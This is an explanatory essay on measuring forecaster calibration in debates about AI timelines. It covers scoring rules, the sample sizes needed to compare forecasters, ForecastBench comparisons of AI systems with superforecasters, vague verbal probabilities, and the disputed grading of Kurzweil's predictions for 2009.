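# Why it is hard to tell who is well calibrated in the debates about AI timelines and capabilities

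## What calibration is and what a fair test of it would need

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. Meteorologists and psychologists have measured calibration since the 1950s, mostly in people who forecast rain or answer general-knowledge questions.

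Calibration also matters in arguments about artificial intelligence. Researchers, executives and commentators have disagreed for decades about when AI will reach human level and what it will be able to do before then. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level is called a timeline. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive work, and there is no agreed test for it. Published timelines differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, while a large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for a closely related threshold. An outsider who cannot settle the technical arguments may reasonably ask whose past confidence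 was justified. That is partly a question about calibration, and a hard one to answer.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Under the standard definition, given by Dawid in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, a forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 30 per cent of the events to which they give a 30 per cent chance occur in the long run. Calibration therefore applies only to groups of forecasts. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) points out that a 70 per cent forecast is not a mistake just because the event fails to happen. If someone gives 70 per cent to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, something has gone wrong.

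To check calibration, one sorts the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. Suppose that Ana, an invented forecaster, answers twenty yes-or-no questions about the coming year:

| Ana's stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| All | 20 | 8 | 40% |

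Ana is perfectly calibrated. If only two of the five events she rated 80 per cent likely had happened, she would have been overconfident at that level. Real data are never this neat, and twenty answers are far too few to tell skill from luck.

Accuracy is different from calibration. Ana leaned the right way on 16 of the 20 questions. Someone who also got 16 right while claiming certainty every time would be just as accurate but badly calibrated.

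Discrimination is the extent to which a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A second forecaster, Ben, knows only that about 40 per cent of such questions come out yes. He gives 40 per cent for all twenty, and eight of the events happen. He is as perfectly calibrated as Ana, but nobody could tell from his forecasts which eight to expect. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) similarly note in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* that a rain forecaster who always gives the long-run average is well calibrated but never comes near a definite answer.

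A third forecaster, Cleo, sorts the questions into the same three groups as Ana but gives them probabilities of 1, 90 and 99 per cent where Ana gives 10, 60 and 80. She discriminates as well as Ana does but is overconfident.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

To compare the three, one needs a score that takes in both qualities. The oldest in common use comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its present form it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

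B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. On that scale, his ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, while stating the 30 per cent base rate each time would have scored 0.42.

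Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs. Statisticians call such a score proper, and not every plausible rule qualifies. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website where people forecast public questions, gives the example of a rule that awards the probability placed on the correct answer. Under that rule, someone who believes that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six can expect 0.72 points for saying so and 0.80 for saying 5 per cent. Under the Brier score, forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they believe.

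In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed that the Brier score divides exactly into three parts. Put the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Let group k hold nₖ forecasts at probability pₖ, let fₖ be the share of them that came true, and let f be the share that came true overall. Then:

B = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term measures calibration, and zero is perfect. The second measures discrimination and is subtracted, so more discrimination lowers the score. The last is the uncertainty in the questions themselves, which the forecaster can't change. It is largest when half of the questions come out yes. Murphy called the second term "resolution", but forecasters now mostly use that word for the decision that a question has come out yes, no or at a certain value.

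| | Calibration term | Discrimination term | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score | Logarithmic loss per question, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.145 | 0.66 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 | 0.97 |
| Cleo | 0.036 | 0.095 | 0.24 | 0.181 | 1.03 |

Cleo gets a better Brier score than Ben, although his calibration is perfect and hers is not. Their numbers are invented, but real forecasts show a similar pattern. In the US National Weather Service forecasts that Bickel and colleagues examined, discrimination counted for roughly ten times as much as calibration. Discrimination also got worse as forecasts looked further ahead, while calibration hardly changed. Good calibration is therefore only a modest sign of forecasting skill.

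Murphy devised the split for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues observe that with questions of different kinds, the base-rate term depends only on how the questioner happened to arrange the alternatives. Questions about AI are mixed in this way. Rewording "Will any model pass this test by June?" as "Will every model fail it?" changes the base rate, even though the forecast concerns the same event. A rain forecaster has to beat the local climate record, but arguments about AI have no such obvious yardstick.

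The logarithmic score, which is also proper, uses only the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and takes its logarithm. With base-2 logarithms and the sign reversed, the result is a loss in bits. In the weather example in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, a forecaster who gives rain a 25 per cent chance loses 2 bits if it rains and about 0.4 bits if it stays dry.

The logarithmic score is especially convenient for comparing people. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the difference between two forecasters' total losses on the same independent questions is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A difference of one bit means a ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of the forecaster with the lower loss, and two bits mean 4 to 1. Ana lost 13.2 bits over the twenty questions and Ben lost 19.4. The difference, about 6.3 bits, means that the outcomes were about 77 times as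 probable on Ana's forecasts as on Ben's. An observer who had trusted both equally should now favour Ana by about 77 to 1.

This rule penalises confident misses heavily. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99 to 99.9 per cent gains a forecaster 0.009 points if right and loses 2.3 if wrong (in natural logarithms). Cleo gave 1 per cent to something that happened and 99 per cent to something that did not. On the logarithmic score she drops behind Ben, and she would have scored better by saying 50 per cent every time. Both scores are proper, but they rank Cleo and Ben in opposite orders. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers used forecasts of world events and found that conclusions can vary greatly from one proper rule to another. Some participants in the AI debates speak in near-certainties, so how they would rank depends a good deal on how heavily a rule should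 penalise a confident miss.

### What a fair test requires

Scores of either kind presuppose the right data. A fair test of someone's calibration needs five things:

1. stated probabilities;
2. clear resolution criteria, meaning a written rule for what counts as yes or no, by what date and according to which source;
3. many independent questions;
4. outcomes within reach;
5. a complete record.

Weather forecasters come closer to having all five than anyone else, and their history illustrates why each matters.

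In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, published results for 1,951 predictions that he had graded by confidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues report that those he graded "almost certain" came true 98.5 per cent of the time, and those he graded "doubtful" 78.7 per cent. His grades clearly separated more likely predictions from less likely ones, but we can't measure his calibration because "doubtful" is not a number we can compare with 78.7 per cent. Modern forecasters state a percentage, which can be compared with how often their predictions come true.

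A fair test of calibration needs a precise definition of the event being forecast, because small differences in the definition can change the verdict. Researchers who studied about 6,000 rain forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, did not know whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of rain (less than a hundredth of an inch), so they ran the analysis both ways. The six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated if traces counted as rain, but put the chance of rain too high if they didn't.

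The Weather Bureau gathered rain forecasts from all over the United States between April 1967 and March 1968. One calibration curve uses more than 16,800 of them, and for the nearest forecast period the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 3 percentage points on average. Bickel and colleagues had about 12.8 million forecasts, from three providers at 734 stations over two years. With that much data, even modest faults are easy to see. For example, when The Weather Channel gave a 70 per cent chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84 per cent of the time.

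Independence is the one requirement that weather forecasters only partly meet, since a single storm can determine the outcome at many stations. Bickel and colleagues assume independence, acknowledge that the assumption is false, and add that correcting for dependence would widen the range of results that count as calibrated. Metaculus may change the weight of highly correlated tournament questions. The problem is likely to be worse for AI, because one unexpected advance can decide dozens of questions in the same direction.

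Quick outcomes supply data and also let forecasters learn. In his 1950 paper, Brier examined 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. A year later, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City were overestimating the chance of rain across most of the probability range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect they were hedging, since the public forgives a false warning of rain more readily than a failure to predict it. The figures for 1967–68 were much better, which Murphy attributed partly to the years of practice in between.

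Even the best records have gaps, which matter less if their causes have little to do with whether the forecasts were right. Bickel and colleagues lacked 5 to 6 per cent of the possible cases, mostly because a station was down for maintenance or its readings failed a quality check. We can't assume the gaps are so harmless when a record consists of the predictions people happen to remember.

### The people who argue about AI

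Five overlapping groups do most of the arguing. AI researchers give their views in surveys and interviews; Andrej Karpathy, one of the best known, said in late 2025 that AGI was a decade away. The heads of AI companies tend to give the shortest timelines, and they benefit from optimistic forecasts, which attract money and talent. Sceptics doubt that present methods will reach AGI or, like Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect economic change to take decades even if the technology advances quickly. Writers on AI risk include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who in late 2025 moved his own estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. The fifth group is professional and serious amateur forecasters, including superforecasters, who were selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments that consisted mostly of short-term questions. Sarma and colleagues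 note that the researchers have expertise in the subject and the superforecasters in forecasting, and that there is no evidence yet on how to weigh one against the other.

Only the forecasters routinely attach probabilities to questions with written criteria. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, explains that even they get little feedback on the questions that matter most, because forecasts about the distant future can't be checked until then. Everyone else meets almost none of the requirements for a fair test. Sarma and colleagues found no resolved forecasts of AGI, and describe past predictions as largely informal, with vague targets and no systematic tracking.

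Most obstacles to judging these people's calibration arise only once they have stated a probability, and usually they haven't. Muehlhauser (2019) found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that people who made forecasts ten or more years ahead had rarely quantified their confidence. In the AI debates, people usually give an adjective or a date instead. An adjective such as "imminent" gives the reader no clearer a probability than Cooke's "doubtful" did.

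"AGI in 2030" might name the year by which the speaker thinks AGI is as likely as not, the single likeliest year, or the earliest year worth planning for. The first reading is testable in principle, because across many such forecasts the event should arrive by the stated date about half the time if the forecasters are well calibrated. Psychologists run a stricter test, in which they ask people for a low and a high value for an uncertain quantity, with a 1 per cent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 1 per cent chance that it is above the high one. The truth should then fall outside the range 2 per cent of the time, but in the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, it did so 20 to 50 per cent of the time. To test timelines this way, a forecaster would have to give early and late dates, with percentages attached, for many milestones.

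Surveys of researchers collect probabilities, but the public generally sees a median. Lichtenstein and colleagues stress that calibration is essentially a property of individuals, and pooled answers can hide large differences between them. A median of 2047 doesn't help readers decide which respondents to believe.

A speaker's confidence can't replace the missing numbers either. Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian, someone who assigns and updates probabilities according to the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. Two such people could hold timelines fifty years apart, and each would expect the record to support their forecasts.

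## How many resolved predictions are needed to judge a forecaster

If two people with opposite timelines can each expect their predictions to prove correct, we can judge between them only by checking resolved predictions. This takes more predictions than most people would guess, even when they are all independent, and predictions about AI rarely are.

### Checking one person's probabilities

Suppose that someone says "80 per cent" ten times and is right six times. That looks like overconfidence. But a perfectly calibrated person's hits vary by chance, like tosses of a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and the probability of six or fewer is:

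P(X ≤ 6) = Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(10, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.12

If a calibrated person makes ten predictions at 80 per cent, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will come true. Exactly six is still some evidence of overconfidence. That result is 2.8 times as probable for someone whose "80 per cent" predictions come true 60 per cent of the time, so it gives about 1.5 bits of evidence for that explanation.

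*T-Cal* (2022), a paper on testing predictive models, describes the formal version of this check. The check is an exact binomial test at each stated probability, with a stricter threshold if there are several. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, a forecaster who makes ten predictions at 80 per cent fails only if five or fewer come true. Someone whose real rate is 70 per cent gets five or fewer right only 15 per cent of the time, so the test would usually miss their overconfidence. Ten out of ten wouldn't show underconfidence either, because a calibrated forecaster gets that result 11 per cent of the time.

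A useful test also needs power, meaning a good chance of catching a fault of a given size. Let p₀ be the claimed probability and p₁ the true rate. A two-sided test that wrongly accuses a calibrated person 5 per cent of the time, and catches the fault 80 per cent of the time, needs about this many independent predictions:

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

| Claimed probability | True rate | Predictions needed |
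|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 17 |
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 75% | 528 |

Detecting a miscalibration half as large takes roughly four times as many predictions. These counts are also for a single probability level, so someone who spreads forecasts evenly over five levels would need nearly 700 to have 137 at each. Grouping neighbouring levels reduces that total, but *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) warns that the choice of groups is fairly arbitrary and lets an analyst fudge the result, intentionally or not.

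Simulations give numbers of the same order. In one set-up in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), the tests had little power with 50 forecasts and satisfactory power with 200, though in an easier set-up 50 were enough. In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023), some simulated forecasters who hedged and made very noisy forecasts appeared well calibrated until the samples grew.

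Real forecasters' biases are often small enough that detecting them takes many predictions. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that systematic bias added 0.0023 to the Brier score for events with a fixed time and about 0.011 for events whose timing could vary. The square roots of those figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 10 percentage points. AI milestones have no fixed time, so the larger error is probably the better guide. At the 80 per cent level, detecting it would take well over a hundred predictions.

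### Telling two forecasters apart

People who follow the AI debates usually want to know which of two people to believe. Suppose each event in a set has a true chance of 70 per cent, and Dora says 70 per cent every time while Emil says 60. When an event happens, Dora's Brier score is better by 0.07 (0.09 against 0.16). When it doesn't, hers is worse by 0.13 (0.49 against 0.36). On average, her score is better by 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question.

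The luck in each question is much larger than that. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposal for testing AI forecasters against prediction markets, derive the variance of the difference between two Brier scores on one question:

Var = 4q(1 − q)(b − p)²

Here q is the true chance, and b and p are the two forecasts. For Dora and Emil the standard deviation is 0.092, nine times Dora's expected gain. Over n questions the standard error of the average gap is 0.092/√n, so the expected gap reaches two standard errors only at 336 questions. Even then, the observed gap will be smaller than two standard errors about half the time. An 80 per cent chance of a significant result requires about 660 questions.

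Over 100 questions, Emil finishes ahead about 12 per cent of the time. MacKay (2025) works through a similar case in *Who has the best probabilities?*, in which the true chances are all 50 per cent. A forecaster who is always 10 points off beats a perfect one 16 per cent of the time over 100 questions and 2 per cent of the time over 400. Using the logarithmic score doesn't solve the problem. Dora gains an average of 0.031 bits per question on that score, so she needs about 32 questions to gain one bit. Ana beat Ben by 6.3 bits in only 20 questions because their forecasts were much further apart.

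As a rule of thumb, MacKay also suggests that if two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by 0.1, their average scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. He won his mathematics department's first World Cup forecasting tournament, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and he attributes the win to luck.

Contests with more entrants are no more reliable at identifying the best forecaster. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) describes a simulation that treated the forecasts of the winner of a 57-person contest as the true chances. She still came first only 28 per cent of the time, and would have needed about 576 matches for a 95 per cent chance of winning. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments of 100 questions. A contestant whose probabilities were typically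 10 percentage points off beat one who was 15 points off in 78 per cent of tournaments, and luck had even more influence on who won in a field of hundreds.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate how many predictions it takes to show that a forecaster is better than the market, assuming the two typically disagree by 15 points. Showing an edge of 0.02 in the Brier score takes about 350 predictions, and an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. In their simulation, three artificial forecasters had information that the market lacked, but none had a statistically significant lead after 350 predictions. The same difficulty affects experiments on forecasting methods. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports an experiment with 202 questions. The smallest difference in logarithmic loss that it could reliably detect ranged from 0.023 to 0.061, and all four differences it measured were smaller than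 0.023.

In all these comparisons, the forecasters answer the same questions. If Dora and Emil answered questions about different events, each still with a true chance of 70 per cent, they would each need about 1,680 questions instead of 336. Real question sets also differ in difficulty. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) analyses one set of AI forecasts in which the question accounted for 85.2 per cent of the variation in Brier scores and the model for 0.5 per cent. Participants in the AI debates mostly choose their own questions, so differences in their average scores would come more from the questions than from the forecasters.

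### ForecastBench in 2026

Noise obscures the rankings even in ForecastBench, a large and professionally run test of AI systems' ability to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and asks the systems 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. Half are "market questions" from prediction platforms, and half are "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as economic statistics. The human benchmark is a set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024.

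Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that in October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. They extended the trend and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* later projected March 2027 from a straight line fitted to Brier scores, and May 2027 from one fitted to a new index.

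AI systems caught up sooner. On the new index a perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 50. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). On 29 June a system from the company Cassi AI passed them on those questions. In mid-July the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. By the autumn the overall standings were 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best AI, in the figures given by Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

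The July announcement reported a p-value of 0.41 for the gap in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, 41 per cent of the time. The p-values for the leading xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. The Forecasting Research Institute added that many of the confidence intervals overlapped substantially and that the results might shift as more questions resolved. Some of the movement during the year was real, because better systems kept joining.

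In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) counted only 57 resolved market questions with superforecaster answers. On those, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than that of the market prices. Cassi's was 0.0220 better than the market's on the questions it had answered. Judging by the intervals Dominus reports, the difference of 0.0047 between these two margins is less than half its standard error. Both samples would have to be nearly 30 times as large for a gap that small to reach two standard errors.

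Dominus also noticed that the superforecasters' index on market questions had fallen by 4.7 points between April and August, although their forecasts were two years old and hadn't changed. ForecastBench sets the scale by the average difficulty of the market questions, and this average rose by 36.9 per cent as the pool of resolved questions changed. This lowered everyone's index without changing the ranking on those questions, so the drop did not reflect a decline in skill.

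A larger sample would reduce chance error but not any bias in the comparison. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and did little updating. The AI systems and those forecasters also answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty.

Metaculus avoids the second difficulty by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions in each tournament. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that in early 2026 a team of ten professionals led the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. The 95 per cent interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. As a likelihood ratio, this result favours the professionals by about 3.4 to 1, or less than two bits. In the next round they led by 0.26 points, with a p-value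 of 0.935 (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year before the spring tournament, the professionals had led by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 28. The bots' improvement is therefore well established, but it is unclear which team is now better.

### Predictions that stand or fall together

For their sample sizes, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume that questions are independent, which they consider reasonable for markets on varied topics. Predictions about AI are less independent than they look, because so many of them depend on the pace of progress. A forecaster who underestimates that pace will probably expect AI to pass exams, write software and earn money later than it does.

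Statisticians express the loss of information as an effective sample size. If every pair among n outcomes has a correlation of r, their average is as noisy as the average of this many independent outcomes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty predictions with a correlation of 0.3 carry the information of 20/6.7, or about three.

| Correlation between outcomes | Effective number from 20 predictions | From 100 | Upper limit |
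|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Adding more predictions of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent predictions can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between predictions. If r is above about 0.007, a record of any length provides less information than 137 independent predictions.

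The 0.3 is only an illustration, but plausible assumptions can produce it. Suppose that AI progress over the next few years is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of twenty milestones has a 77 per cent chance of arriving on time if progress is fast, and a 23 per cent chance if it is slow. A forecaster who can't tell which to expect gives each milestone 50 per cent, and over many such periods she would be perfectly calibrated. But in any single period, she will probably see about 15 milestones arrive on time, or about 5. Someone who assumed the milestones were independent would calculate a 4 per cent chance of a result at least that lopsided and conclude that she was badly calibrated. The actual chance in this example is about 70 per cent.

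The same mistake exaggerates the evidence for her bolder rival, who was sure that progress would be fast and gave every milestone a 77 per cent chance. If 15 of the 20 milestones are reached, multiplying the separate likelihood ratios favours him by about 13 to 1. But the two forecasters disagreed only about whether progress would be fast, and she had given that an even chance, so the correct ratio is about 2 to 1.

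Splitting one claim into several makes a forecaster's record look like more evidence than it is. Suppose one person gives an 80 per cent chance, and another 40 per cent, that AI will match experts on a hard science exam by a certain date, and it does. That result favours the first forecaster by 2 to 1. If both had given the same figures for each of five subjects, which AI systems nearly always master together, an admirer of the first could count five independent successes and claim a ratio of 32 to 1. A critic can likewise count one slow year as ten failed predictions.

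The remedy is to score each prediction on the probability the forecaster would give it once the earlier outcomes are known. After AI has matched the experts in physics, both people would put the chance of it matching them in chemistry close to 100 per cent, so the chemistry result adds almost nothing to the comparison. People in the AI debates seldom state these conditional probabilities, so whoever keeps score has to guess them or count the whole group of predictions as one.

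Tournament organisers use cruder corrections, such as the weights Metaculus gives to correlated questions. When Metaculus repeated its spring ranking of the bots without these weights, the top ten bots were the same, and only the eighth and tenth swapped places. The questions ranged from elections to the climate, so correlation could distort the result less than it could in a list of predictions about AI alone.

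Forecasters who judge the same evidence also tend to be wrong in the same direction, and Aldous acknowledges that his simulations leave this out. If five people with short timelines all do well in a year of fast progress, their success is mostly due to their shared view of progress. We would learn little from that year about which of the five is the best forecaster.

### What a single outcome can show

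One outcome can still count heavily against someone who was nearly certain and wrong. If one person gives an event a 1 per cent chance, another gives it 50 per cent, and it happens, the likelihood ratio is 50 to 1 in favour of the second, or 5.6 bits. Dora would need about 180 questions to gain as much over Emil. If the first person had said 0.1 per cent, the ratio would be 500 to 1. Correlation between questions doesn't weaken this evidence, because it comes from a single outcome.

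Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. If the event happens, the evidence favors the second forecaster by 50 to 1, but if it doesn't, the evidence favors the first by only 99 to 50, about one bit. Extreme confidence is therefore the easiest thing to test in a short record, though a test is much better at discrediting it than at confirming it.

How much a single miss should change an observer's mind about a forecaster depends on what the observer thought before. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the forecaster's "99 per cent" claims come true only 70 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance that they come true 99 per cent of the time. After one miss, the 10 per cent rises to 77 per cent, provided that nobody picked the claim out because it had failed. A short series is more conclusive. Over 29 independent claims at 99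 per cent, a calibrated forecaster has two or more misses only 3 per cent of the time, while one who is right 90 per cent of the time has that many in 80 per cent of cases.

A disagreement about AI forecasting itself comes close to such a test. Bastani and colleagues recount that Nate Silver, a statistician known for election forecasts, expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected 1 to 2. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions by November 2026. If Silver had given this a 5 per cent chance within two years and Cowen 80 per cent, the outcome would favour Cowen by 16 to 1. If Silver had instead given it 30 per cent, the ratio would be less than 3 to 1. Bastani and colleagues report only the ranges of years, so we can't tell which figure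 is nearer to what Silver believed.

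## Vague wording and disputed resolution

Silver and Cowen named ranges of years and mainly left out how sure they were. Most predictions about AI leave more open. Someone who says that AI will probably be doing most office work before long hasn't said what counts as office work, how much "most" is, when "before long" ends, how likely "probably" is, or who will decide whether it has happened. A supporter and a critic can fill those gaps differently in good faith, so the supporter may judge the prediction correct while the critic judges it wrong.

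The Brier and logarithmic scores can't settle a dispute over whether a predicted event happened, because both are calculated from an outcome already recorded as 1 or 0. If people disagree about the outcome, the same forecaster can look skilled or unskilled depending on which outcome is used.

### Words for probability

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds the phrase meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planners had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. He wondered whether they had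 really agreed on the board's 28 earlier estimates.

No attack came. Among the people who had approved the sentence, some took "serious possibility" to mean 20 per cent and others 80 per cent. The warning gets a Brier score of 0.04 on the first reading, which is very good, but 0.64 on the second, which is far worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

Kent proposed a short vocabulary in which "almost certain" would mean 93 per cent, give or take 6, and "probable" 75 per cent, give or take 12. He wanted to keep "possible", without any adjective, for things to which nobody could attach odds. Some colleagues laughed, and others, whom he called the poets, argued that he was giving language a bogus precision and that many readers would take away only a general impression whatever the writer did. Kent said that the point about readers was true and that he deplored it. *The Definition of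 Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark's companion survey of intelligence readers, gave him some support, finding general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement on most other terms.

American intelligence agencies later adopted an official scale of this kind, but it does little to help readers unless the numbers appear beside the words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from real intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. When the sentences used only words, people's ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 per cent on average. Printing the numbers in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66 per cent. A link to the official table, or a note that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the word, made little difference.

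Even professional forecasters disagree about what "likely" means. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50 per cent or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One possible reason is that even a 10 per cent chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to people who know what avalanches do. Wintle and colleagues note that people read such words differently depending on how severe the outcome is. People arguing about AI use the same words for company revenues and human extinction, so there is little reason to expect "likely" to mean the same thing in both cases.

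### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The best-documented dispute over the other kinds of vagueness concerns Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who believes that information technology improves along predictable exponential curves. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Few futurists have made so many dated predictions, and Kurzweil has also graded his own.

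Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marks this correct. His evidence includes music players clipped to sleeves, processors in hearing aids and clothes with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He argues that "personal computer" should cover anything that computes and serves an individual, not only products sold under that name. On the same reading, he marks as correct his claim that most portable computers would have no keyboard, because cameras, phones and music players count. He rates as "essentially correct" his claim that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He gets close to a dozen by counting the devices on a person's desk, and adds that multi-core processors will soon take the total past it.

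A prediction can be read so loosely that it comes true but is useless for judging the forecaster. The journalist John Rennie gives an example in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). In a 2005 talk, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. Rennie replies that if Kurzweil meant only that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, many people in the audience already had such a device in their pockets. Everyone would have given that version of the claim a probability near 100 per cent, so its success doesn't distinguish Kurzweil from other forecasters.

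Words such as "common" cause similar trouble. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he defended this by pointing to particular kinds of chip, such as image sensors, in which stacked designs were already usual. Rennie cites a market survey forecast that such chips would have about 6 per cent of the non-memory market by 2015. Kurzweil also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. The first popular apps of this kind appeared in the second half of 2009, and he argued that "commonly" did not mean everywhere. For displays that project images onto the eye, he considered it enough that some existed, since he had never said they would be common.

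The date was open to argument too. Kurzweil had expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM was building one to start work in 2012. He counts such near misses as "essentially correct" because he says the book gave its predictions by decade. But the chapter opens with "It is now 2009", which most readers would take to mean the year.

### Who does the grading

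How accurate Kurzweil's predictions appear depends mainly on who grades them. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Nine people from two internet forums made 531 gradings, and a second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, made 204.

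| Graders | Statements | True or nearly so | False or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 57% |

The remaining statements are those that Kurzweil called partially correct or that the volunteers couldn't decide on. Kurzweil counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct in one tally and 127 out of 147 in another. Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, gave him 7 per cent, but used a different set of predictions, taken from a Wikipedia list.

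Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, and told the volunteer graders not to mark a prediction down for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true. But he also told them to give no benefit of the doubt and to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected. Each grader had to decide what words such as "many" and "routinely" meant, so they didn't share a standard, which may explain part of the gap between the two groups. The Youtopia group also chose which statements to grade, and wasn't told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours.

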